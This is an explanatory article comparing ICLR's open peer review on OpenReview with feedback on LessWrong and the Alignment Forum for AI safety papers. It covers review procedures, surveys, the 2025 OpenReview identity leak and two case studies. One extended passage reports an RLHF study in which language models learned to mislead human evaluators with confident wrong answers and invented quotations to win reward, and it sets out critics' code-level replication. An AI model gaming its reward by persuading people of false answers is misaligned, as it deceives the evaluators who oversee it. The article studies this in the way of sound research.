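# Public peer review on OpenReview compared with LessWrong and Alignment Forum comment threads as feedback on AI safety papers

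## How does a safety paper get feedback on OpenReview and on the forums?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it first appears as preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. Public feedback on these papers comes mainly from the website OpenReview and from two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Many machine-learning conferences and workshops use OpenReview to collect submissions, reviews and author replies, and publish some or all of them. One of these conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. LessWrong is a general forum that grew out of an online community interested in human rationality. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to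 pursue the aims their designers intend.

OpenReview began in 2013 as a way for conferences to experiment with reviewing. The Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018, after a test version that July, and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page quotes the Alignment Forum's founders, who wanted an online hub where established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join the field.

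Hardly any studies compare the two kinds of feedback directly. Most measurements of OpenReview cover machine learning as a whole, and safety papers are a small part of the sample. Most of what is known about the forums comes from single cases and their users' opinions.

### The route through ICLR

Suppose three researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, and believe it can detect when the model is lying. In September 2025 they submit a paper about it to ICLR 2026.

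ICLR required the abstract by 19 September and the full paper, with at most nine pages of main text, by 24 September. Its reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not see each other's names, and a paper that reveals who wrote it is rejected without review (a "desk rejection"). For each submission, at least one author with a suitable publication record must register to review three or more papers. Anyone who is an author on three or more submissions must review at least six. Reviewers look through the abstracts and bid for the papers they want to read.

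ICLR opened reviewing on 10 October 2025, according to *Who Pays for Open Review?*, for which Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected the conference's entire public record. Each assigned reviewer writes an assessment and gives a rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Reviewers have no duty to read the appendix, so it is risky to put the probe paper's most important control experiments there. ICLR scheduled the reviews to appear publicly on OpenReview on 11 November, without the reviewers' names.

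The author discussion, also called the rebuttal, comes next, and ICLR planned to run it until 3 December. The authors answer each review in comments and may upload a revised paper with one extra page, which software compares with the original. Reviewers may change their scores. If a reviewer objects that the probe detects the topic of a conversation rather than lying, the authors have about three weeks to run a new control and report the result, though reviewers and area chairs may ignore a revision that strays far from the original paper. Anyone else logged in to OpenReview may also comment, either publicly or to the reviewers and organisers only, but must use their own name.

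In the last stage, the reviewers confer privately with the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviewers and recommends acceptance or rejection. This stage mattered more than usual in the 2026 round, because ICLR froze the discussion and reset the scores after reviewers' identities leaked in November 2025. Decisions came out on 25 January 2026, four months after the paper deadline. The probe paper would have received its first outside criticism about seven weeks after submission.

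A paper submitted to ICLR stays on OpenReview whether it is accepted or rejected. ICLR adds the authors' names to every submission after the decisions. Authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline cannot delete it, and their names appear immediately. ICLR does not treat a rejected paper as archival, meaning the final published version, and the authors may submit it elsewhere. The old reviews remain online, where the next venue's reviewers can find them.

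ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four per reviewer and about four per reviewed paper. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers and gives its acceptance rate as 27.4%, but it calculates that rate from a total that includes some 5,000 withdrawn papers, many presumably withdrawn after discouraging reviews. It accepted 39% of the papers that stayed until a decision. These totals cover every branch of machine learning, and ICLR's list of subject areas mentions safety only alongside fairness and privacy, as one of the "societal considerations".

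The procedure for ICLR 2027 is nearly the same, with a tighter calendar. ICLR scheduled the reviews for 5 November 2026, the author discussion for the two weeks up to 18 November and the decisions for 16 December. Reviews remain public and anonymous, and ICLR still requires outside commenters to sign their comments. The limits on submissions have changed. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper where nobody has the publication record to serve as a reviewer. The one-paper limit applies to the probe paper's three authors if they are new to machine learning. ICLR reports that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers and that, once reviewed, these papers were accepted at about half the rate of papers by authors on the programme committee. The programme chairs say they want to save reviewers' time now that AI tools make it easy to produce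 something that looks like a paper. In a Mastodon post in October, Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027, about three times the previous year's number.

Under ICLR's new *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use a large language model to write or edit a review must disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves. Senior organisers may check that original text, but the authors never see it.

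### How much the public sees

ICLR is unusual in publishing everything. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, distinguish three policies, and reviewers stay anonymous under all of them:

- **Fully open reviewing**, as at ICLR: the conference publishes the reviews of all submissions, and rejected papers stay visible.
- **Partially open reviewing**, as at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS): the conference publishes reviews of accepted papers after the decisions, and authors of rejected papers may choose to release theirs. The public may comment, under their own names, once the decisions are out.
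- **Closed reviewing**, the practice of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) until 2025: only the authors, the reviewers and those who oversee them see the reviews, and the public cannot comment.

If NeurIPS rejected the probe paper, no one outside the review process would know unless its authors chose to make the rejection public. Under its old policy, ICML did not publish reviews even for accepted papers, so readers could not have known what doubts the reviewers had raised. Rao and colleagues write that ICLR lets the public comment anonymously, but ICLR's rules for 2026 and 2027 require everyone except the authors, reviewers and organisers to sign their comments.

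Workshops, the smaller and more specialised meetings held alongside big conferences, do not automatically follow the host conference's review policy. OpenReview lets each organiser choose who sees submissions, reviews and comments, so a workshop at ICLR can keep its reviews private. Authors who care whether there is a public record need to check the workshop's settings. They can try a workshop first and still submit to ICLR, which does not count a paper as already published if it has appeared only at a workshop without proceedings.

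### The route through the forums

The three researchers can put a preprint online and post a summary on LessWrong the day they finish, without waiting for ICLR, because its rule against double submission exempts papers on websites without peer review. Early posting is common. Zhao and colleagues found that 38% of the ICLR 2026 papers that reached a decision had been on the preprint server arXiv before reviewing began. Posting early does give up some of the anonymity of double-blind reviewing, as a reviewer who reads the forums may recognise the paper.

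Anyone can open a LessWrong account. Moderators look over a newcomer's first contributions, and after that the user can post and comment without anyone's permission. No organiser assigns readers to the probe paper, and readers don't have to respond to it. A specialist may find the flaw in the control experiment within hours, or the post may drop off the front page without a substantive reply.

Getting onto the Alignment Forum is harder. Only members can post or comment on it directly, though everything on it also appears on LessWrong. According to its *Welcome and FAQ*, from around 2021, it has about 50 to 100 members, most of them researchers at AI companies and alignment organisations or their collaborators. Members can promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong, so an outsider publishes there and hopes that a member or administrator promotes the post. An administrator's answer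 in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* listed three ways to become a member in the site's early days: writing comments that members promote, being known for good alignment work, or attending certain events.

In 2021 a researcher publicly objected to this arrangement in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The researcher had worked for months on a post summarising 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and had then failed to get membership after "a long and opaque process". An administrator replied in the comments that the forum was open about rejecting almost all applications, and that a message through the site's chat button would usually have got an answer within a day. The administrators saw membership as similar to a seat on a conference committee. Authors did not need it, because anyone could post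 on LessWrong and ask for the post to be promoted to the Alignment Forum.

The researcher who complained was only partly satisfied, and wrote that getting a safety paper into an AI conference and discussing it there had been easier than getting a post onto the Alignment Forum, where an outsider could do little except wait and hope. The administrators answered that explaining every refusal would take two or three full-time staff. The two sides disagreed largely because they meant different things by "closed". The administrators were judging how easily an outsider can read the discussion and get a reply, and by that measure the forums are more open than most journals. The complainant meant the right to join the discussion directly, which the Alignment Forum does withhold. This is one person's case from five years ago, but it shows a practical difference between the two routes. ICLR gives authors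 several written assessments when it rejects a paper after review, whereas someone whose post stays on LessWrong may never learn whether an Alignment Forum member considered it.

On the forums, each post and comment has a karma score, the sum of its votes, and comments with more karma generally appear higher in the thread. Users with more karma add more points per vote, especially when they cast a "strong" vote, so long-standing contributors have more influence over the order. Comments also have a separate agreement score, which does not affect their position. A comment arguing that the probe detects topics and not lies could therefore appear at the top of the thread with a negative agreement score, because readers found it worth reading but thought it wrong. On OpenReview, readers' votes do not affect the order of reviews, and the area chair judges which reviewer has the better argument.

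Posts tend to lose attention while they are still new, and LessWrong runs an annual review to correct for this. Users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which have proved most valuable. In *Review AI Alignment posts*, an administrator invited people who had asked for better reviewing in the field to try the annual review on alignment posts from 2021. The administrator had not had time to build and maintain a dedicated process for alignment research and presented this as a stopgap, but thought it was promising because many of the voters worked on alignment themselves. A review of the probe paper could draw on a year of follow-up work by other groups, which no ICLR reviewer has in October. Someone would still have to volunteer to write it.

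The table sets ICLR's procedure beside that of the forums.

| | ICLR on OpenReview | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who comments? | About four assigned reviewers and an area chair; any logged-in outsider | Anyone with a LessWrong account; only members directly on the Alignment Forum |
| Is anyone obliged to? | Yes, the assigned reviewers | No |
| How fast? | About seven weeks to the first reviews, three to four months to a decision | From hours to never; the annual review comes about a year or more later |
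| Under what name? | Reviewers anonymous, outsiders under their own names | Account name, which may be a real name or a pseudonym |
| Does a decision follow? | Yes, acceptance or rejection | No; a member may promote the post to the Alignment Forum |

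## Which kind of feedback finds the faults in a safety paper?

A careful reader can find some faults in the text of a paper, such as a missing comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. Faults in the code usually stay hidden until someone runs the experiment again. In one case, ICLR accepted a safety paper, and critics later published on LessWrong what they had found in its code.

### A paper on how models learn to mislead

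Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters make mistakes, and the reward model learns to reproduce them. If confident but wrong answers get high scores, training can make a language model more convincing without making it more accurate.

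In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it on bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues wrote that they had used a "standard RLHF pipeline". The paper's importance depends largely on whether the pipeline was standard, because an effect that appears when nobody is trying to cause it may also be present in the chatbots people use.

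The researchers gave their models two tasks. In the first, a language model received a question about a story and two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. The stories come from the QuALITY dataset and average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained one version with a reward model made for this task and another with a reward model made from general preferences, collected on a website where users compare chatbots' replies. In the second task, the language model wrote a program and earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for the problem.

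Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Training barely improved the models at either task, but evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often and accepted more of the wrong ones.

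| Set-up | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

### What the critics found in the code

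Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) published their critique, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, on LessWrong on 1 December 2025. They had set out to extend the original paper by replacing human feedback with AI feedback, not to refute it, and began by rerunning the original code on the story questions with the general reward model. At first they got the expected pattern, in which the reward model's scores rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model was giving the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the starting model that the original authors had released chose B 88.5% of the time, which they had not known.

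The critics then found that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to assess whether the shortened text was enough to answer each question, and in 86–88% of cases it was not. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the language model's argument, but no part of the story.

The language model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not check it. The reward model could still give a high score to an argument that sounded good, so the language model could score higher by inventing quotations than by attempting a correct answer.

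The code for the programming task also cut text, though less severely. It shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and stopped the model's programs at 384 tokens. The critics suspect that this limit encouraged dense code that is hard for people to check, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect in that task.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer Meta model that accepts much longer texts. They also asked the language model to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

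This is good evidence that the missing text mattered, but it does not refute the whole paper. The critics repaired one of the three set-ups. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they never tested the main finding, that people accept more wrong answers after training.

The critics also changed several things at once. When they removed the story text again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original pattern, although the critics attribute it entirely to the missing text in their summary. They reasonably argue that a result is fragile anyway if it disappears with a newer model or slightly more realistic instructions. But a model that is only guessing could still have become better at persuading people, and it would take a new human study to find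 out.

In a reply at the end of the LessWrong post, the original authors say they limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They still consider the deception of human evaluators unintended, because they never prompted or trained the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving. They add that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

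The reply makes a fair case for studying a judge who knows too little, but it defends the word "standard" less convincingly. The human evaluators had the whole story, though little time to read it. The original authors also cite earlier experiments in which judges could not see the full story, but those judges had help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. According to the critics, the paper does not mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward model did not see them. The results are still evidence that RLHF can produce persuasive wrong answers when neither model has the facts, but they are much weaker evidence about training in which both models do.

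The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they object that we can learn little from this experiment about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

### Replication found the faults, and LessWrong published them

The critics needed months to find and confirm all this. The work began during Fluri's 2024 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley. The critics sent the paper's first author some initial results in late 2024 and more in June 2025. Each run of the repaired experiment took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the critics could do only one run at a time.

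An ICLR reviewer with several papers to assess cannot do this much work on one of them, and a casual forum reader is unlikely to try. The critics did it because they wanted to build on the result. They needed the public code to find the problem, since the paper's text gave no sign of it. Whatever ICLR's reviewers asked about, the paper still described its pipeline as standard after review and did not mention the missing text.

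LessWrong let the critics publish unfinished work. They had delayed publication, partly because computing time was scarce, and eventually released everything they had. No organiser had to decide whether one repaired set-up out of three was enough. Readers could also see the original authors' defence on the same page.

The comments added smaller points. One commenter wrote that later papers had cited the result as a natural example of misalignment. In their reply, the original authors describe it as a "model organism", a deliberately constructed example of bad behaviour, but neither the commenter nor the later papers' authors had understood it that way. This matters to anyone relying on those later papers. The commenter also suspected a labelling mistake in the critics' last test. The labels do not match the critics' own list of changes, though the surrounding text makes the test clear.

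The same commenter asked Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, to look for bugs in the original code. It found the shortened inputs and a few possible errors in the training algorithm, which the commenter had not checked. The commenter already knew about the shortened inputs, so this was not a blind test. Still, it suggests that a reviewer or forum reader can now inspect a paper's code with little effort, though they would have to run the experiment to confirm that a bug changed the result.

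Chandna and colleagues later published the critique in the blog post track at ICLR 2026. ICLR has therefore published both the paper and the critique. In the ICLR version, the critics briefly summarize the original authors' position but leave out their reply. The wording is also a little more confident. On LessWrong the critics warn that their experimental evidence "is not comprehensive", whereas at ICLR they call it partial but add that the bugs alone are enough to threaten the paper's conclusions. The LessWrong version is more useful for judging the dispute.

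### A missing control in a prize-winning paper

A second case is an interpretability paper on the geometry of language models. ICLR 2025 chose it for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive, and it also won a best-paper award at an ICML workshop. The paper studies how a language model represents concepts as directions in a space with a very large number of dimensions. It reports that the concepts in a category form the corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and that concepts in a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", are at right angles to each other in a specific way.

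In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts and found the same shapes and right angles. Even concepts with opposite meanings passed the test for a hierarchy.

They trace the right angles to whitening, a step that rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. In a space with many dimensions, this makes almost everything nearly perpendicular to everything else. Two directions picked at random in 2,000 dimensions, for example, will typically be within one or two degrees of a right angle. The polytopes are also unsurprising, because when there are far fewer points than dimensions, almost any set of points forms the corners of one. The original measurements may be accurate, but they cannot show that the model organises its concepts by meaning if meaningless concepts give the same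 result.

A reader could have suspected this fault without opening the code, which was not true of the fault in the RLHF paper. They only had to ask what the method would give on random data. A good reviewer or commenter can ask this on the first day, and the authors can answer it during a three-week author discussion.

### How well do conference reviewers do?

ICLR's reviewers often ask for missing tests. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the criticisms in reviews of 4,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. When reviewers criticised experiments, they most often complained about weak or missing baselines (the simpler methods or controls that a result has to beat), too few datasets, missing ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) and poor reproducibility. The papers came from all of machine learning,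 and the researchers did not check whether the complaints were justified.

Authors have less reason to expect a discussion with their reviewers. OpenReview stops displaying a score once the reviewer changes it, but Kargaran and colleagues saved the scores from before and after the author discussion. At ICLR 2025, authors took part in the discussion of 73% of reviews and reviewers in only 50.5%. About 75% of scores stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. Reviewers took part in 87% of the cases where the score rose, but in only 39% of those where it did not change.

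A paper's score can rise without the authors fixing a fault. The best predictors of a change were the reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' scores, and disagreement between reviewers shrank by about 9% during the discussion, so some reviewers may have moved towards their colleagues. Authors who answered with evidence did better than those who defended themselves vaguely, but Kargaran and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A higher score still matters considerably to authors, since ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average score rose and 8% of those whose score did not move.

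Rao and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the reviews themselves. They took one review of each accepted paper at ICLR 2023, where reviewing is fully open, and at NeurIPS 2022, where it is partially open. That gave 4,244 reviews, all from before the release of ChatGPT, so that AI-written reviews would not distort the comparison. They then had GPT-5 score each review on three measures:

- **Correctness** is the share of a review's checkable statements about the paper that are true. ICLR's reviews averaged 87.6% and NeurIPS's 81.1%.
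- **Completeness** is the share of the paper's claims that the review mentions in some form, leaving out the summary section. The averages were 48.5% and 46.2%.
- **Substantiation** is the share of criticisms that the reviewer supports with reasons or examples. NeurIPS was slightly ahead, at 88.2% against 87.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-5 flagged at least one statement about the paper as incorrect in 61% of the ICLR reviews and 78% of the NeurIPS reviews.

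ICLR's lead is weak evidence that openness improves reviewing, because the two conferences differ in other ways, one of which directly affects the correctness score. GPT-5 could check reviews only against the final version of each paper. If a reviewer had complained of a missing experiment and the authors then added it, the complaint would look false unless the authors had mentioned the addition in their replies. ICLR's authors had more time to explain their changes, since its discussion lasted about six weeks, compared with two at NeurIPS. Rao and colleagues point out this problem. They also had no access to closed reviews, left out rejected papers, and checked GPT-5's correctness and completeness scores against only a small set of human judgements.

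These scores also don't measure whether a reviewer found the most important fault. A review of the RLHF paper could have got full marks on all three measures by describing the experiment accurately, covering every claim and giving reasons for each criticism, without mentioning the shortened stories.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. Kargaran and colleagues found that more confident reviewers wrote more about weaknesses and gave lower ratings. In Rao and colleagues' sample, confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.16) and almost not at all with the other two measures. A safety researcher who gets a harsh review from a self-declared expert has good reason to check each objection before accepting or dismissing it.

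There appears to be no comparable measurement of forum threads. The nearest figure is from Rao and colleagues' survey, in which about 30% of authors said that outside comments on their conference papers had helped them improve a paper. The RLHF and geometry cases are known because someone found a fault, so they can't be used to estimate how often commenters miss one. A study of the forums would have to include the many posts that nobody examined closely.

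## What do incentives and anonymity do to the feedback?

ICLR's reviewers read a paper because the conference assigns it to them. They are unpaid, unlike reviewers for the Alignment Journal, and because they are anonymous, they get no public credit for a careful review. Some presumably take part only because ICLR requires authors to review. ICLR says it will drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor work, but this is a mild penalty for people who didn't want to review in the first place.

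Forum commenters choose what they read and build a reputation under a lasting account name. A useful comment earns them karma and perhaps the respect of people who work on the same problems. Their comments, including foolish ones, stay on their profile.

### The argument for online discussion

In the LessWrong post *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, Wei Dai (2017) argued that online discussion filters research better than a conference does. Wei Dai was responding to people who said peer review saves researchers time by keeping out cranks and long-refuted ideas that would otherwise swamp them. In Wei Dai's experience, readers could spot such posts with little effort. They could judge work in their own speciality directly and rely on votes and other people's comments for the rest.

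On this view, a forum has two advantages. Every specialist can see all the new work in the field, and only one of them needs to recognise a promising idea and draw attention to it. Commenters also have reason to think before they write, because everyone can see who made a bad argument.

The first advantage depends on a specialist reading the post. One commenter, who had given up on LessWrong, replied that academics had given up on filtering because it takes so much effort. Another described an article that two anonymous reviewers had greatly improved by finding important flaws. The same people might have ignored it online, but as reviewers they had to look for faults and write a couple of pages each. The second advantage has a drawback, since a commenter who fears the consequences of being wrong may also hesitate to criticise someone influential.

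Another participant asked whether a funder such as Open Philanthropy should set up a mailing list for academics in AI safety and award grants based on the discussion. The respondent said that online discussions probably work as well as they do partly because no money depends on them, and that they might become politicised if grants did. The respondent recommended keeping a variety of research institutions with different cultures, and not making academic publication a condition of funding.

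Nobody in the thread had evidence for this, but it plausibly limits the case for forums. People there already compete for status. One prominent user admitted that he or she found it very discouraging to post something and get no response, and had clever things to say only when there was status to gain. Wei Dai, who devised a theory of rational choice called updateless decision theory, replied that status was a significant motive for that work too, and that the theory would probably not exist without online forums. If employers or funders in AI safety consider forum reputations, money already depends indirectly on the discussion.

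### What reviewers and authors report

Conference reviewers' own accounts of their motives come mainly from a survey by Rao and colleagues. ICLR 2025's programme chairs emailed it to that year's authors, reviewers and organisers in late August 2025, and 2,385 people completed it. About 40% were PhD students, a quarter were professors, and 79% had recently been both authors and reviewers at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers estimate that about 11% of the reviewers and 6% of the authors responded, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. All the respondents had taken part in ICLR, which is fully open, so they may be friendlier to openness than the field as a whole. The results do not separate safety researchers from other respondents.

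Of the respondents who had reviewed, 48% said they felt more incentive to write a good review when a conference might publish it, and about 15% disagreed. However, the comparison of ICLR with NeurIPS gave only weak evidence that the reviews themselves are better. In written answers, 61 respondents wanted conferences to name reviewers, or at least the worst offenders.

A third of reviewers feared being identified from a published review. Most respondents (80%) said openness does not change how critical they are, while 12% said it makes them more critical and 6% less. But among those most afraid of being identified, 26% soften their criticism and 17% sharpen it. Respondents who had changed their tone mentioned avoiding public fights, fear of retaliation and concern for the authors' chances elsewhere. Anonymity therefore seems to matter most to a minority who would otherwise hold back.

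People who comment without being assigned to a paper are more cautious still. Asked about conferences that allow public comments, 44% said they would comment only anonymously, 24% were comfortable using their own names and 32% were not comfortable commenting at all. By these answers, about three-quarters would not comment under ICLR's rule that outsiders must sign. The rule does address a real complaint from some respondents, who described authors anonymously praising their own papers and rivals attacking them. LessWrong's pseudonyms are a compromise, because they hide a commenter's legal name but anyone who wants to keep a good reputation under a pseudonym still has to behave well.

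Enthusiasm for openness has fallen since 2013, when Soergel and colleagues surveyed ICLR participants after the conference first used OpenReview. The later survey's questions were similar to theirs but not identical.

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who feel more pressure or incentive to write well | 45% | 48% |
| Authors who say outside comments helped them improve a paper | about 60% | about 30% |
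| Respondents who think open reviewing makes decisions fairer | about 75% | about 57% |
| Respondents comfortable commenting under their own names | 45% | 24% |

The people who joined a new conference's experiment in 2013 were probably more enthusiastic about it than today's much larger group of participants. Still, a researcher who submits to ICLR can't count on useful comments from outsiders. A few respondents wrote that they rarely see public comments on their own or others' papers.

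### The cost of a public rejection

Respondents worried most about resubmission bias, the tendency of reviewers to mark a paper down when they know another venue rejected it. About 42% ranked it first among five possible effects of publishing rejected papers. Rao and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Stelmakh and colleagues showed this bias in novice reviewers.

The worry affects where people submit. Among authors, 28.4% said they sometimes avoid fully open conferences, and 235 of the 411 who gave reasons mentioned resubmission bias. Some said they or a close collaborator had substantially revised a rejected paper and then received word-for-word copies of the old reviews from the next venue. Others objected that a careless or hostile review stays attached to a paper permanently, even if it was wrong or the authors have since fixed the problem. A few thought this hurts junior researchers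 most.

Only 27% of respondents therefore wanted conferences to publish every rejected manuscript, although 89% favoured publishing at least the reviews of accepted papers. Some authors hold unfinished work back from open conferences for the same reason. Several respondents welcomed this because it saves reviewers' time, while others regretted it because they had used submissions to get feedback on early work. A safety researcher can get that feedback on a forum without a formal rejection, but a harsh thread also stays online, and a later reviewer could find it. It is unknown whether that lowers scores as a recorded rejection does.

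### The leak of November 2025

Anonymity failed partway through the author discussion for ICLR 2026. ICLR says it learned on the morning of 27 November 2025 that a bug in OpenReview let outsiders retrieve the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour. An hour after that, ICLR learned that a dataset with details of some 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the total, was already circulating online. It asked the sites hosting the data to remove it, and that afternoon it stopped reviewers from editing their reviews.

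Early the next morning the organisers found that someone had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. They deleted the comments and suspended public commenting, and OpenReview blocked the commenter's account.

By then people had begun to use the names. ICLR heard of possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and its investigation found that third parties had harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe multiple reviewers. Reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. ICLR also received reports that people might have known about the bug since 11 November, the day the reviews were due to appear. If so, any score change during the discussion could have resulted from pressure.

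ICLR ended the reviewers' discussion and restored every review and score to what it was before the discussion began. It had considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided that this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. It also gave each paper a new area chair, so that nobody would know whom to pressure. The new area chairs read the original reviews and any discussion so far, and tried to judge how the discussion would have ended. ICLR banned community members who took part in the misconduct and rejected their papers, though many cases involved outsiders.

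In its retrospective, ICLR reported that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the repair had worked. But the overall pattern could look normal even if individual authors lost out. An author who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase and had to hope the new area chair would find the exchange convincing.

The same bug did far less damage elsewhere. ACL Rolling Review, which serves conferences on language processing, called the effect on its reviewing "very minor" in its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025). Nearly all its reviews were final before the leak, and only a few late ones could have changed under pressure. NeurIPS, in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, called confidentiality fundamental to its integrity and warned that it would act against anyone who exploited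 the leaked names.

The leak is strong evidence that anonymity protects decisions as well as reviewers' comfort, because some people tried to influence reviewers once they knew the reviewers' names. It is weaker evidence about systems in which everyone signs from the start. ICLR's reviewers had expected their names to stay secret when they wrote, and the names leaked while they could still affect whether a paper was accepted. Forum commenters have no acceptance decision to influence, so there is less reason to bribe them. Friends, employers and collaborators can still pressure them, and a pseudonym only partly protects against that.

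Even without a leak, a published review may reveal who wrote it. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) presents a system that tries to find the paper an anonymous reviewer submitted, by comparing the review's technical interests and writing style with those of papers and author replies. It often ranked the right paper near the top of several hundred candidates. The tests used signed reviews from a journal platform, with the names removed, so that the answers could be checked. Every test included a paper by the reviewer, which would not always be true at ICLR, and the pool of candidates was much smaller than ICLR's. But ICLR requires many authors to review, and it publishes their papers and replies alongside the reviews. In a small speciality like AI safety, a colleague might recognise a reviewer without software, from an objection that person often raises.

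### When reviewers can tell who wrote the paper

Double-blind reviewing is also meant to keep authors' reputations out of the ratings, but a preprint lets reviewers look up who wrote a paper. Zhao and colleagues used preprints to estimate how much reputation affects ratings at ICLR 2026. They counted a paper as effectively open if it had appeared on arXiv before reviewing began, and as blind if it had not appeared there by the time of the decisions. They excluded papers posted in between. Among papers that reached a decision, 5,189 were open and 6,700 were blind.

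They measured reputation mainly by the author's institution, scored on a ten-step scale using a world ranking for universities and an AI model's judgement for companies. In their model, revealing the author changes a paper's expected rating by γ(π − π̄), where π is the author's reputation, π̄ is the average reputation of all authors, and γ is the weight reviewers give to a reputation they can see. If γ is positive, well-known authors gain from being visible and little-known authors lose.

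Famous authors may write better papers, so ratings could rise with reputation even under perfect anonymity. The researchers therefore estimated γ as the rise in rating per step of reputation among open papers minus the corresponding rise among blind ones. They did this in three ways because most papers have several authors.

| Whose reputation counts? | Rise per step, blind | Rise per step, open | Extra rise over the whole scale | p-value |
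|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first author's | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.06 points | 0.306 |
| The most reputable author's | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.14 points | 0.041 |
| The average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.19 points | 0.008 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. The first-author result is not statistically significant, and only the result for the average would remain significant after a standard correction for running three tests. Even 0.19 points is small, since one of four reviewers raising a score from 4 to 6 increases the paper's average by 0.5. But reputation mattered most for papers with middling scores, where a small difference can decide acceptance, and hardly mattered for papers that were clearly good or bad.

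The study cannot establish that seeing the names caused the difference. Authors who posted early came from more prestigious institutions on average, and leading groups may also be more likely to post their best papers early. Zhao and colleagues therefore call their estimate an upper bound on the effect of reputation. However, many reviewers of the "open" papers probably never looked up the authors, and the effect on those who did could exceed that bound. The researchers also cite an earlier study of five years of ICLR, which found that early posting had only a small effect on acceptance and that the effect was similar for well-known and little-known authors.

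To separate the effect of an author's name from the quality of the paper, they asked five AI models to rate 600 of the papers several times, changing only a description of the author. Four of the five gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the description changed from a little-known researcher to a famous one with over 100,000 citations. This isolates the effect of reputation, but only in AI models that were told the author's standing. The result is a warning to reviewers who let a model suggest a score, but it is only indirect evidence about human judgement.

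A LessWrong post published before review could influence ratings in the same way as a preprint, though nobody has measured this. Reviewers who recognise the paper may also have seen other people's opinions of it. The three newcomers with the lie-detecting probe would probably lose little by being recognised, and they could easily gain more from a commenter who spots the faulty control before they submit.

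### Criticism from friends and colleagues

Forum authors often want more criticism than they get. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, adamShimi (2021) announced an unofficial project with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret to review Alignment Forum posts in depth. adamShimi wrote that people tended to comment on whatever was closest to their own research, whereas a lucky author in an established field gets a thorough review. The three hoped to learn what makes a review useful and eventually to write guidelines for an official process.

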